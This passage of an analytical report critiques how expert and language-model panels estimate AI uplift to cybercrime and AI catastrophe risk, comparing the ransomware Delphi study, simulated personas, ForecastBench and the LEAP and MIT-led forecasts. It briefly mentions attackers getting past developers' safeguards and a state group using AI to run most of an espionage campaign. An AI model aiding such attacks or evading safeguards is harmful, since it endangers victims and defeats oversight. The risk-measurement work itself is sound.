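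Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert whose answer with AI was only a third of the baseline had overlooked the baseline. In every run that uses this expert, the loss also falls to about a third of what it would be at the baseline value for that factor. The organisers could have caught this automatically with a form that displays "your answer is 67% below the baseline" as soon as somebody types the number. The expert could then correct a slip or explain a real reason, such as criminals wasting time on bad AI advice.

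### Extreme losses, partial success and defenders who stand still

Murray and colleagues asked the experts to estimate averages, and warn that people find it hard to account for rare, extreme losses when doing so. Suppose 99% of victims lose $200,000 and 1% lose $50 million. The average loss is about $700,000, but an expert who pictures a normal incident will say something close to $200,000. The PERT curve adds to the problem because it has a fixed maximum, so the simulation can never draw a larger loss. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate total risk where losses have fat tails, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

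The simulation also produces expected yearly losses, not the losses of any particular year. The two are close for attacks on small firms, which number in the thousands every year, but not for a rare attack, such as one on a power grid. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying likelihood by consequence applies to these rare attacks, because an expected loss of $200 million a year could mean a 2% chance each year of losing $10 billion.

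The models treat every step as a complete success or a complete failure. The cybersecurity expert who reviewed the baseline pointed out that an attacker who gets about 60% of the data they wanted can often still extort the victim. The ransomware scenario also counts an attack as successful only if the group both steals the data and encrypts the systems. Under the baseline values, 85% for theft and 80% for encryption, both work 68% of the time, but at least one works 97% of the time if the two are independent. The model counts attacks where only one works as harmless, though they would still hurt the victim. This matters increasingly because some gangs now steal data without encrypting anything.

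The defenders in the models also don't react to AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, which may be true for a year but is a weaker assumption for longer periods. They also assume that every attacker has full access to the system's abilities, and suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards. That factor should apply only to the uplift, not to the whole risk. If AI would triple the losses and 40% of equally active groups could get past the safeguards, the total would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 times the baseline. Multiplying the tripled total by 40% would give 1.2 and understate the uplift by three-quarters.

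These omissions make the estimated risk too high. The model also leaves out the link between success rates and the number of groups, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, and this probably makes the estimate too low. We have no reason to expect the errors to cancel. An organiser could at least gauge how large they might be by rerunning the simulation with, for instance, twice as many groups, and then with success rates cut by a third.

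## Using language models as panellists

The nine human experts in the ransomware study took weeks or months to answer questions about one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to answer as five different security specialists in turn. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and its members may charge several hundred dollars an hour. When Lorenz and Fritz put the ransomware questions to five simulated experts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two rounds took 11 minutes and cost $11.

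The number of estimates grows quickly. The human experts gave 50 each, covering five levels of AI capability. The simulated experts worked with ten levels, so a scenario with ten factors and five specialists needs 500 answers. Nine scenarios of that size would need 4,500, each with a range and a reason. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, lists simulated experts as a possible replacement for, or supplement to, human ones. Participants cited the cost of human panels and the shortage of people who know both AI and the field at risk.

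### How a simulated panel works

The organisers write a persona, a short description of an imaginary expert, and put it in the prompt. Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each description includes a bias, such as the defender's conservative view of what attackers can do. Some of the panel's disagreement therefore comes from the organisers, whereas real experts may disagree about things the organisers never thought of.

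The rest of the prompt contains the baseline, with its range, and the hardest test task that the criminals' AI system can solve. It instructs the model to break that task into steps, judge how difficult they are, reason about what such a system could do for an attacker, make a first estimate, consider what its range implies and then give a final answer. Murray and colleagues tried a second round but dropped it because it made no significant difference to the quality of the estimates. One cybersecurity expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

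Lorenz and Fritz stay closer to a human Delphi. The model also plays a mediator, which summarises the first answers anonymously, and the personas then revise theirs. Their rerun of the ransomware study shows that simulated panels can show something very like groupthink. The background sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The human experts took the question to be about the average payment among victims who pay. Four of the five personas on Claude Opus 4.1 instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth, the network defender, answered $575,000 at the lowest capability level. After the summary mentioned one notably higher estimate, the defender lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining that its first answer had been an outlier.

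With GPT-5.1, four personas made the same mistake, but the defender persona kept its answer and noted that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000. Finding an ambiguity like this with a human panel could take a whole round, so running a simulated panel first may be worthwhile just to test the wording.

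### The same scenario answered by people and by a model

Only the ransomware scenario in the study by Murray and colleagues has answers from both human and simulated panels. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. This agreement is weak evidence that the two panels judge alike, because both started from the same baselines and most of these were already high. If 80% of attempts to encrypt a victim's systems succeed without AI, nearly any sensible answer lies between 80% and 100%. Two people who picked numbers at random from that interval would differ by less than 7 points on average.

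Quantities such as the number of criminal groups have no such ceiling, and for these the simulated experts often gave lower figures than the humans, by up to 70%. These shortfalls multiply, so if the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage are each 55% lower, the total loss is about one-eleventh as large. In the simulations, the human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's, in some cases more than ten times larger.

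The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did, even on the questions that divided the humans most, such as whether AI would help an attacker move from one machine to others or get paid. On both questions, the personas gave nearly the same reasoning at every level of capability. They argued that the network's design limits the attacker's movement, and that the victim's finances, backups and insurance decide the payment. They may be right, but the range from such a panel leaves out a view that several real specialists held.

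The language models' uncertainty was similar at all capability levels and smallest for the AI systems of the time, whereas the humans' uncertainty grew with capability.

The model sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because the prompt stated that the system could solve all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack, or a more accurate ranking of difficulty than their own. They also point out that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have pushed them towards steadily rising estimates. Some participants in the earlier pilot reported feeling this pressure, so the experts' smooth increase isn't proof of better judgement.

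### What this means for the other eight scenarios

In two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, the estimated risk fell when attackers got the AI systems of the time. The personas wrote that current tools would cause friction and might mislead their users. This reasoning is hard to accept for an elite state team, which could stop using a tool that slowed it down.

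Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to narrow ranges. In the small-firm scenario, the baseline for attempts per group has a best guess of 200 a year but a mean of about 260. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the best guess to 220, with a range from 170 to 270, the mean of that answer is about 220. The simulation then records a 15% fall, although the expert predicted a 10% rise. The same effect must also have hidden some of the uplift in scenarios where the total still rose. Organisers could avoid it by getting the baseline from the same simulated experts, so that both ranges are equally narrow.

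Most of the study's comparative findings rest on the model alone, because eight of the scenarios do. These include the findings that amateur phishing gets the largest boost from current AI and that no single factor drives the increase in every scenario. Murray and colleagues think the totals may be systematically too low, and recommend using the figures for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. Even these comparisons require the model's error to be about the same size in every scenario. Narrow ranges cause the largest errors where the baseline is most skewed, so they can change the ranking as well as the totals.

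The expert who reviewed the simulated estimates probably couldn't have caught this, since each figure could look plausible on its own. A better check would be to have human experts answer a few questions from each of the other scenarios. If the model's estimates were three times too low in all of them, organisers could correct for it, but if they were too low for phishing and too high for power plants, organisers would have to discard the ranking. Repeating the exercise with another developer's model would also help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two AI systems whose scores defined the state of the art in the study, so it was partly estimating the danger from systems like itself.

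### Which tests compare the answers with the truth

Lorenz and Fritz tested their method, Scalable Delphi, in several ways, but only one test compared a panel's answers with known ones. In that test, the panel estimated hidden scores on three hacking benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym (in which AI systems try to write working attack code for 1,507 known flaws). The estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.87 to 0.95.

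Simple averaging accounts for part of the panels' accuracy. On BountyBench, guessing the average of the other systems' scores on the same type of task gives a correlation of 0.79 with the actual scores, and the panels reached about 0.82 with every name removed. Cybench is a stricter test. There, the correlation was near zero when the panels saw only the numbers, and rose above 0.85 once the prompt named and described the systems. Cybench came out before the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, so the models might have memorised some of the scores. But when Lorenz and Fritz asked for the scores without giving any other information, GPT-5.1 was wrong by 19 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13, compared with less than 5 for each in the test itself.

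This is evidence of validity, but on an easier task than estimating real-world harm. A panel that knows one system scored 60% and a weaker one 22.5% can place a third between them. No comparable data exist on the ransomware damage caused by past AI systems, so the test provides little evidence about the inference gap.

The same exercise also showed that the models' ranges were too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found a starker version of this fault when it asked for 95% ranges for population statistics. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but extra reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration. Conformal prediction did help. This method uses questions with known answers to measure how much wider the ranges must be to contain the truth 95% of the time, then widens new ranges by the same amount. The correction works only if the new questions resemble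 the old ones, which is again doubtful for AI-assisted crime.

The other comparisons show only whether a simulated panel agrees with people. On the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the human Group A by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from Group B by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which group was right, although Lorenz and Fritz present the result as encouraging. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points on average and were mostly higher.

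For the ransomware study, the table gives the median second-round answers for an AI system that can solve the hardest test task.

| Question | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| The two multiplied | 2,000 | about 8,400 | 12,000 | about 158,000 |

GPT-5.1 looks like a fair substitute for the human panellists here, but the choice of model changes the estimated number of attacks nearly 19-fold. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates are also far above the humans', whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5's were well below the humans' in the study by Murray and colleagues. The prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that models don't share a general bias that organisers could correct.

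The written reasons didn't explain the gap. Both panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as police attention and a limited number of places with ransomware operators, about equally often, but gave very different multipliers. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and simulated rationales from all the questions by type of reasoning. The types accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained. An auditor who reads a simulated expert's reasons may learn how it understood the question, but hardly anything about why it chose 175 groups rather than 27.

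Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ice-sheet study. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, Claude Opus 4.1's estimate was close to the humans', GPT-5.1's was still about half, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study was published before both models' training cutoffs, so even close agreement would have been weak evidence.

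They then added a few years of newer measurements to the prompt and reran GPT-5.1, a step that would take months with a human panel. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%. The new data showed almost no departure from the earlier trend, yet the estimate for 2300 under strong warming dropped from about 118 cm to 94 cm. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that this change is the right size. A few years of data is a thin basis for changing a forecast for 2300 that much, and organisers who rerun a panel with every piece of news should check that irrelevant additions do not change the answers.

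### Do five personas make a panel?

Personas are meant to bring different perspectives to the same evidence, so that the panellists' errors differ and partly cancel in the average. If this worked, changing the persona would change the answer about as much as changing the person does. Lorenz and Fritz found that, in the first round of the ransomware questions, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. The mediator's summary reduced the difference between personas to 0.5 points, but the difference between models only to 4.4. When they replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas on the pilot's questions, the panel's average moved by 2 or 3 points.

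*Prompting for Policy* (2025) found a similar result in a much larger experiment, in which a language model used more than 2,000 personas to repeat 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The model was about as accurate as the professionals, including on 2024 and 2025, which its training data didn't cover. But its answers varied very little, and the paper concludes that writing elaborate personas isn't worth the effort.

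Organisers can make the first answers more varied. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) did this by building personas from groups of real survey respondents, which raised a measure of starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, compared with about 18.8 for humans. But discussion still affected the simulated groups differently. Human groups came to agree more on what they preferred, while the simulated groups came to agree more on which considerations mattered. A panel can therefore look diverse at the start without gaining what discussion is supposed to add.

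Using several models should help more than giving one model several personas, but perhaps not much more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.3 that it quotes for people. By the formula for correlated errors, three forecasters at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and nine people at 0.3 to about 2.6. The human figure comes from other research with other questions, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Five personas of a single model are presumably more alike than three different models, because they share all of their training. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters. Running one model many times averages out the random variation in its answers, but not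 the bias that all the runs share.

Models from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also among the more accurate models, whoever made them. An organiser who picks the best model from each company may therefore end up with a panel that makes similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different families, and their errors were more alike than those of two sizes of the same model. That study involved few models, but it seems right that organisers should measure how similar the errors are on seed questions instead of inferring it from the brand.

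For the same reason, the spread within a simulated panel shouldn't be published as the uncertainty range. Lorenz and Fritz consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between models better signals of uncertainty. On the ransomware questions, these would give a range of 27 to 175 criminal groups, which is uncomfortably wide but closer to what the exercise established.

### An automated forecast of catastrophe

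Simulated panels have been used for AI catastrophes as well as cybercrime. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced a public dashboard of forecasts made entirely by language models, without personas. Four models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) each search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale, and the dashboard publishes the median. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models repeat this every week, and the method is a supplement to asking people.

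The main forecast concerns a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the immediate cause.

| By the end of | Median of four models | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The experts answered a similar but not identical question. For 2050, the models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). For the median to be 6%, the other two estimates must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. The published 6% therefore in effect reflects three models, with Opus 5 at least 3 percentage points below each of them.

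Two of the four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and both companies have a commercial interest in how dangerous people think AI is. There is no sign that this affected the forecasts, and Anthropic's two models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, don't simply agree with each other. Still, adding a model from a third company would be an easy improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the models by their scores on a general index of AI capability, which tends to select models that make similar errors. All four also search the same web, so they may find the same published estimates, including those of the human experts they are supposed to supplement.

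### Models against superforecasters

The main argument for trusting the dashboard is that models have become good at forecasting. The evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the same institute, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions, which no system had done before. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the data questions.

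"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time, so it is no reason to think they differ. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure is about 15%, so they may be as accurate as the superforecasters or somewhat worse.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes the result. Its first objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Their old scores therefore have to be adjusted statistically for comparison with those of systems that answer new questions. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to doubt that software can replace its product,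 but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the 2024 baseline among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Some of Good Judgment's other arguments are now out of date. Earlier in 2026, its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on market questions, a lead that had gone by July. It also cited the median superforecaster's prediction that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. *Not So Fast* mentions contests on the forecasting site Metaculus in which professionals beat the bots. The quarterly results collected in *AI forecasting in 2026* show professionals ahead in all four quarters to mid-2025, though one lead was not statistically significant. These results predate the models that reached parity, but the same article adds that professionals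 still lead individual bots in Metaculus's current ranking.

The objection about copying is the most relevant to risk estimates. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, and according to Good Judgment, forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tests whether any forecaster improves on the price. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none scored better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This weakens both sides' case, because neither the best system nor the superforecasters have shown that they know more than the market on these questions.

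A model forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2050 has no reliable market price to start from, no data series to extend and no resolved questions of the same kind. ForecastBench therefore supports using models for the short-term, data-rich parts of a risk estimate much more than it supports the 6% forecast. The dashboard includes one forecast that can be checked soon, a median of 176 for the top score on the capability index on 10 March 2027. If the models get that right, they will have done better than the human panels that underestimated AI progress by years, but the link between capability scores and catastrophe will remain untested.

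## Comparing panels with each other and with later events

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI catastrophe until the catastrophe happens or the deadline passes. Until then, researchers can check whether another panel gives a similar answer, and whether the same panel's forecasts of nearer events come true. Since late 2025 there have been enough forecasts to try both. Comparing panels is hard because the two biggest expert panels on AI risk answered different questions.

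### Three definitions of disaster

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew from a list of 24, so 84 of them rated the category that covers weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no new precautions against AI, and once assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

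On average, the 84 experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by September 2030 under business as usual, and 12% with the precautions. The published interval around the 21.0%, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average would probably vary if the organisers had drawn a different set of similar experts. It isn't an uncertainty range for the catastrophe, and a mistake shared by all 84 experts wouldn't widen it.

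The other panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since mid-2025. It started with 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about disasters of two sizes. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results, which the table compares with the Delphi's.

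| | MIT-led Delphi | LEAP, global catastrophe | LEAP, major harm event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm in eight other areas | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Cause | Each of 24 AI risks separately | AI directly | Any AI-driven event |
| Deadline | September 2030 | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | End of 2050 |
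| Assumption | No new precautions against AI | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | None |
| Published figure | Average expert | Median expert | Median expert |
| Result | 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks | By 2030, 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress | 62% |

The median superforecaster gave the major harm event a 70% chance, and the median member of the public 35%.

### Is the figure for 2031 conditional?

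The Forecasting Research Institute also published forecasts of when the major harm event would happen. Experts and superforecasters both gave an even chance that the event, if it occurs, will happen by 2035. The institute's next sentence gives a 25% chance by 2031 without repeating the "if", so a reader could easily mistake it for an unconditional 25% chance that AI will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031.

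The one-in-four figure is almost certainly conditional too, because it continues the thought of the sentence before it. Both groups also gave exactly 25% and 50%, which suggests that the institute fixed the probabilities and asked for the years. It gave dates in this conditional form for the eighth wave as well, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To get the overall chance by 2031, one therefore has to multiply by the chance that the event happens at all:

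0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

That is about 16% for the median expert, and the same calculation gives about 18% for the median superforecaster. Both figures are approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The Delphi's 21% is 70 times the 0.3% that human experts gave in May–June 2026 for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The dates suggest that the 0.3% comes from the same LEAP wave. It lies between the panel's slow-progress and rapid-progress figures, as it should.

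The definition of an event can greatly change the probability experts give it. In LEAP, the median expert's probability for roughly the same years rises about 50-fold, from 0.3% to about 16%, when the threshold drops from 10% of humanity to 50 deaths or $100 billion. If the Delphi's threshold were as easy to reach as LEAP's lower one, definitions would explain all of the gap except a factor of about 1.4.

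Measured in deaths, though, the Delphi's threshold is much harder to reach. As a rough estimate, suppose that LEAP's probability falls by the same proportion each time the death toll grows tenfold. It falls 50-fold between 50 deaths and 800 million, which is about seven tenfold steps, so each step cuts it by about 42%. A million deaths would then have a probability of about 1.5%. The Delphi's figure is 14 times as high, although it covers only one of 24 risks. Either its experts were thinking mostly of harms other than deaths, or they were far more pessimistic than LEAP's.

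The way the panels asked about financial loss is a likely explanation. Both used $100 billion, but LEAP asked about a single event. MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* reports that the Delphi asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk over five years, which an expert could take to mean the worst single event or the five-year total. At least one expert seems to have meant the total, writing that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, which is presumably $100 billion divided by five. If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, as GovAI estimates, AI would reach $20 billion by causing 4% of the damage. Anyone who reads the question this way should answer close to 100%.

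A few such answers can have a large effect on an average. If 14 of the 84 experts read the question as asking for a total and said 90%, while the other 70 had a single event in mind and said 7%, the average would be about 21% and the median 7%. The organisers report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Their data are public, so anyone can calculate the median.

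The scale may also have raised the figure. The "severe" level ends at $10 billion and the "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion, because the organisers raised the higher threshold after a pilot and left a gap. An expert who expects a $50 billion loss has to choose one of the two. An expert who has no idea what to expect and divides the points evenly among the five levels gives catastrophe a 20% chance.

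Recruitment probably explains some of what remains. The Delphi's organisers invited 826 people from their database and colleagues' suggestions, and 163 completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. The organisers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. LEAP's experts are less likely to have joined because they were worried about AI risk, since many are prominent economists and computer scientists.

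The order of the surveys makes the gap more surprising. LEAP's ninth wave came after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how quickly AI was improving at writing attack code, while the Delphi ended months before. The gap might have been larger if both panels had answered in the same month.

The panels agree more about which dangers are most serious. When the Delphi's experts named their three greatest concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, though only 27% chose it. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. But the panels aren't fully independent. Malcolm Murray, who led the ransomware study, is one of the Delphi's 188 authors, many of whom also served on its panel. Both panels have also drawn on organisations such as RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

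### Do a panel's answers fit together?

Organisers can also test whether a panel's answers obey the rules of probability. This coherence check requires neither a second panel nor a known outcome.

The Delphi's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would turn out catastrophic would be at least

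1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

Including the other six risks, each with a chance of at least 5%, would bring the chance of at least one catastrophe to at least 89%. The organisers warn against reading the results this way. They never asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

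If the risks aren't assumed to be independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe only has to be as high as the highest figure for any single risk, which is 21.5%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that society loses control of AI in general. If it does, each of 18 risks has a 50% chance of becoming catastrophic, and if it doesn't, none will. Each risk then has a 10% chance, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is just under 20%. The panel's answers are therefore as consistent with a total of little more than 20% as with 85%. The organisers could have settled this by also asking for the chance that any of the 24 risks leads to catastrophe. Even the lowest total consistent with the panel's answers, 21.5%, is higher than the 16% that LEAP's answers imply for a major harm event of any kind.

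LEAP's answers can be tested more closely because the institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause, which leaves about 5% for other causes. If progress is slow, the chance from AI is 2%, or roughly 30% of the total, so the total is about 7% and other causes again account for about 5%. This consistency is reassuring because the danger from nuclear war or a natural pandemic shouldn't depend much on how fast AI improves. The calculation is rough because the 30% is the median of the respondents' individual ratios.

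The Delphi's organisers did not ask about risks from other causes, so nobody can run this check on their panel. A commenter on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the organisers' forum post about the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they barely changed, the commenter suggested, AI might just have become associated with existing dangers. One of the Delphi's experts, commenting on a different risk, asked whether to judge the harm itself or the difference from a world without AI. The 21% is not an estimate of uplift, because the panel gave no baseline to subtract.

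### A wording error in the longitudinal panel

An early LEAP survey shows how a panel's organisers can misreport its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

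The institute cannot recover an expert's probability for a scenario from the predicted share of votes alone. Suppose one expert is certain that the state of AI in 2030 will be debatable and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. That expert answers 23% but sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. This expert also answers 23% if giving the expected share, but answers zero if giving the likeliest share.

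Forum commenters raised the problem, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a blogger known as titotal, set it out in full. The institute corrected its report in late 2025, and the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The correction also dealt with an earlier complaint that the scenario closest to reality may still be a poor match, since the others can be even further off.

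A commenter under titotal's post objected that even the slowest scenario was too optimistic about AI. Rapid progress since then has weakened that objection, but the format was still flawed because respondents who expected even slower progress than that scenario described had no way to say so.

The error also limits how far readers can use the ninth wave. Its slow and rapid figures are conditional, so turning them into an overall forecast requires a probability for each scenario. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the median expert gave 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress and 2% overall. If the vote shares were probabilities, moderate progress would have a 49% chance, and the three figures would be consistent with a risk of about 1.2% in that scenario. But if the experts gave rapid progress a 40% chance, the overall figure would be at least 2.6%, and their answers would conflict. To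 find out which is the case, a survey would have to ask for the scenario probabilities directly.

### The attack that forecasters did not expect

In forecasts of nearer events, respondents to the worm survey and the 2022 tournament all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Forecasts of attacks are harder to assess. One useful case is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which 67 people on a forecasting site answered between 19 December 2025 and 1 July 2026. The question concerned attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, in 19 large countries. The crowd's final forecast for "Yes" was 4%, and the organisers resolved the question as "No".

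The crowd was right, but its final forecast of 4% may overstate its skill, because there was hardly any time left for an attack by then. A forecast made in December, with more than six months to go, would be a much better test. The site's archive charts the crowd's estimate for each day, so anyone assessing the forecasters should score the whole period.

For a "Yes", the attack had to make substantial use of AI, disrupt operations and be attributed to a state-backed group by a credible source. The threshold for disruption was low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million was enough. Each of the other conditions had been met before, at least loosely. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign, but espionage without disruption did not count. In another survey, half the respondents at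 critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year, but few of those attacks can have been publicly attributed to a state.

The "No" therefore means that nobody had publicly reported a qualifying attack by the deadline. The organisers resolved the question on the day it closed, so an attack in June that investigators traced to a state in August would not have counted. An attack on Poland would not have counted either, because Poland was not on the list of countries.

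This result barely tests the Delphi's 21%. At a constant rate, a 21% chance over five years is about a 2.5% chance over the period of the RAND question. Someone who accepted the Delphi estimate would have given a 97.5% probability to no catastrophe in that period, and someone who put the five-year risk at 1% would have given 99.9%. The RAND question covered much smaller attacks, which should be more frequent. If they were ten times as frequent as the Delphi's catastrophes, the chance of at least one in the period would have been about 22%, so even then a half-year without one is only mild evidence against the Delphi.

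LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. It is still clearly relevant to how willing governments are to intervene, but scoring only the exact question would ignore it.

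### Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI

The LEAP forecast most closely related to the ransomware study is about the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with a projection that continues the 2022–2025 growth rate of about 27% a year.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Past growth continues |
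|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The median expert expects losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects growth in losses to slow to about 12% a year after 2028, which puts the 2031 forecast below the trend. Experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario. The trend may well not continue, but individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse than simple rules such as extending a trend, so the panel will have to forecast more accurately than the trend to show that it adds anything.

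The 2026 total will be available in 2027, but it won't show which scenario's forecast was accurate. A total of $28 billion, for example, would be halfway between the two forecasts. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so nobody will know until then which forecast to score, and the other will never be tested. Reported losses also depend on how many victims contact the FBI.

These forecasts also help to explain the disagreement about catastrophe. The rapid and slow forecasts differ by $6 billion in 2026, $15 billion in 2028 and $24 billion in 2031. Interpolating linearly between these years gives a total difference of about $70 billion by the end of 2030 and $95 billion by the end of 2031. This counts only losses that victims report to the FBI, and worldwide losses are much larger. In a world of rapid progress, the median LEAP expert therefore seems to expect AI to add well over $100 billion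 to cybercrime losses in total, while putting the chance of a single event on that scale, or one that kills 50 people, at only about 16% by 2031.

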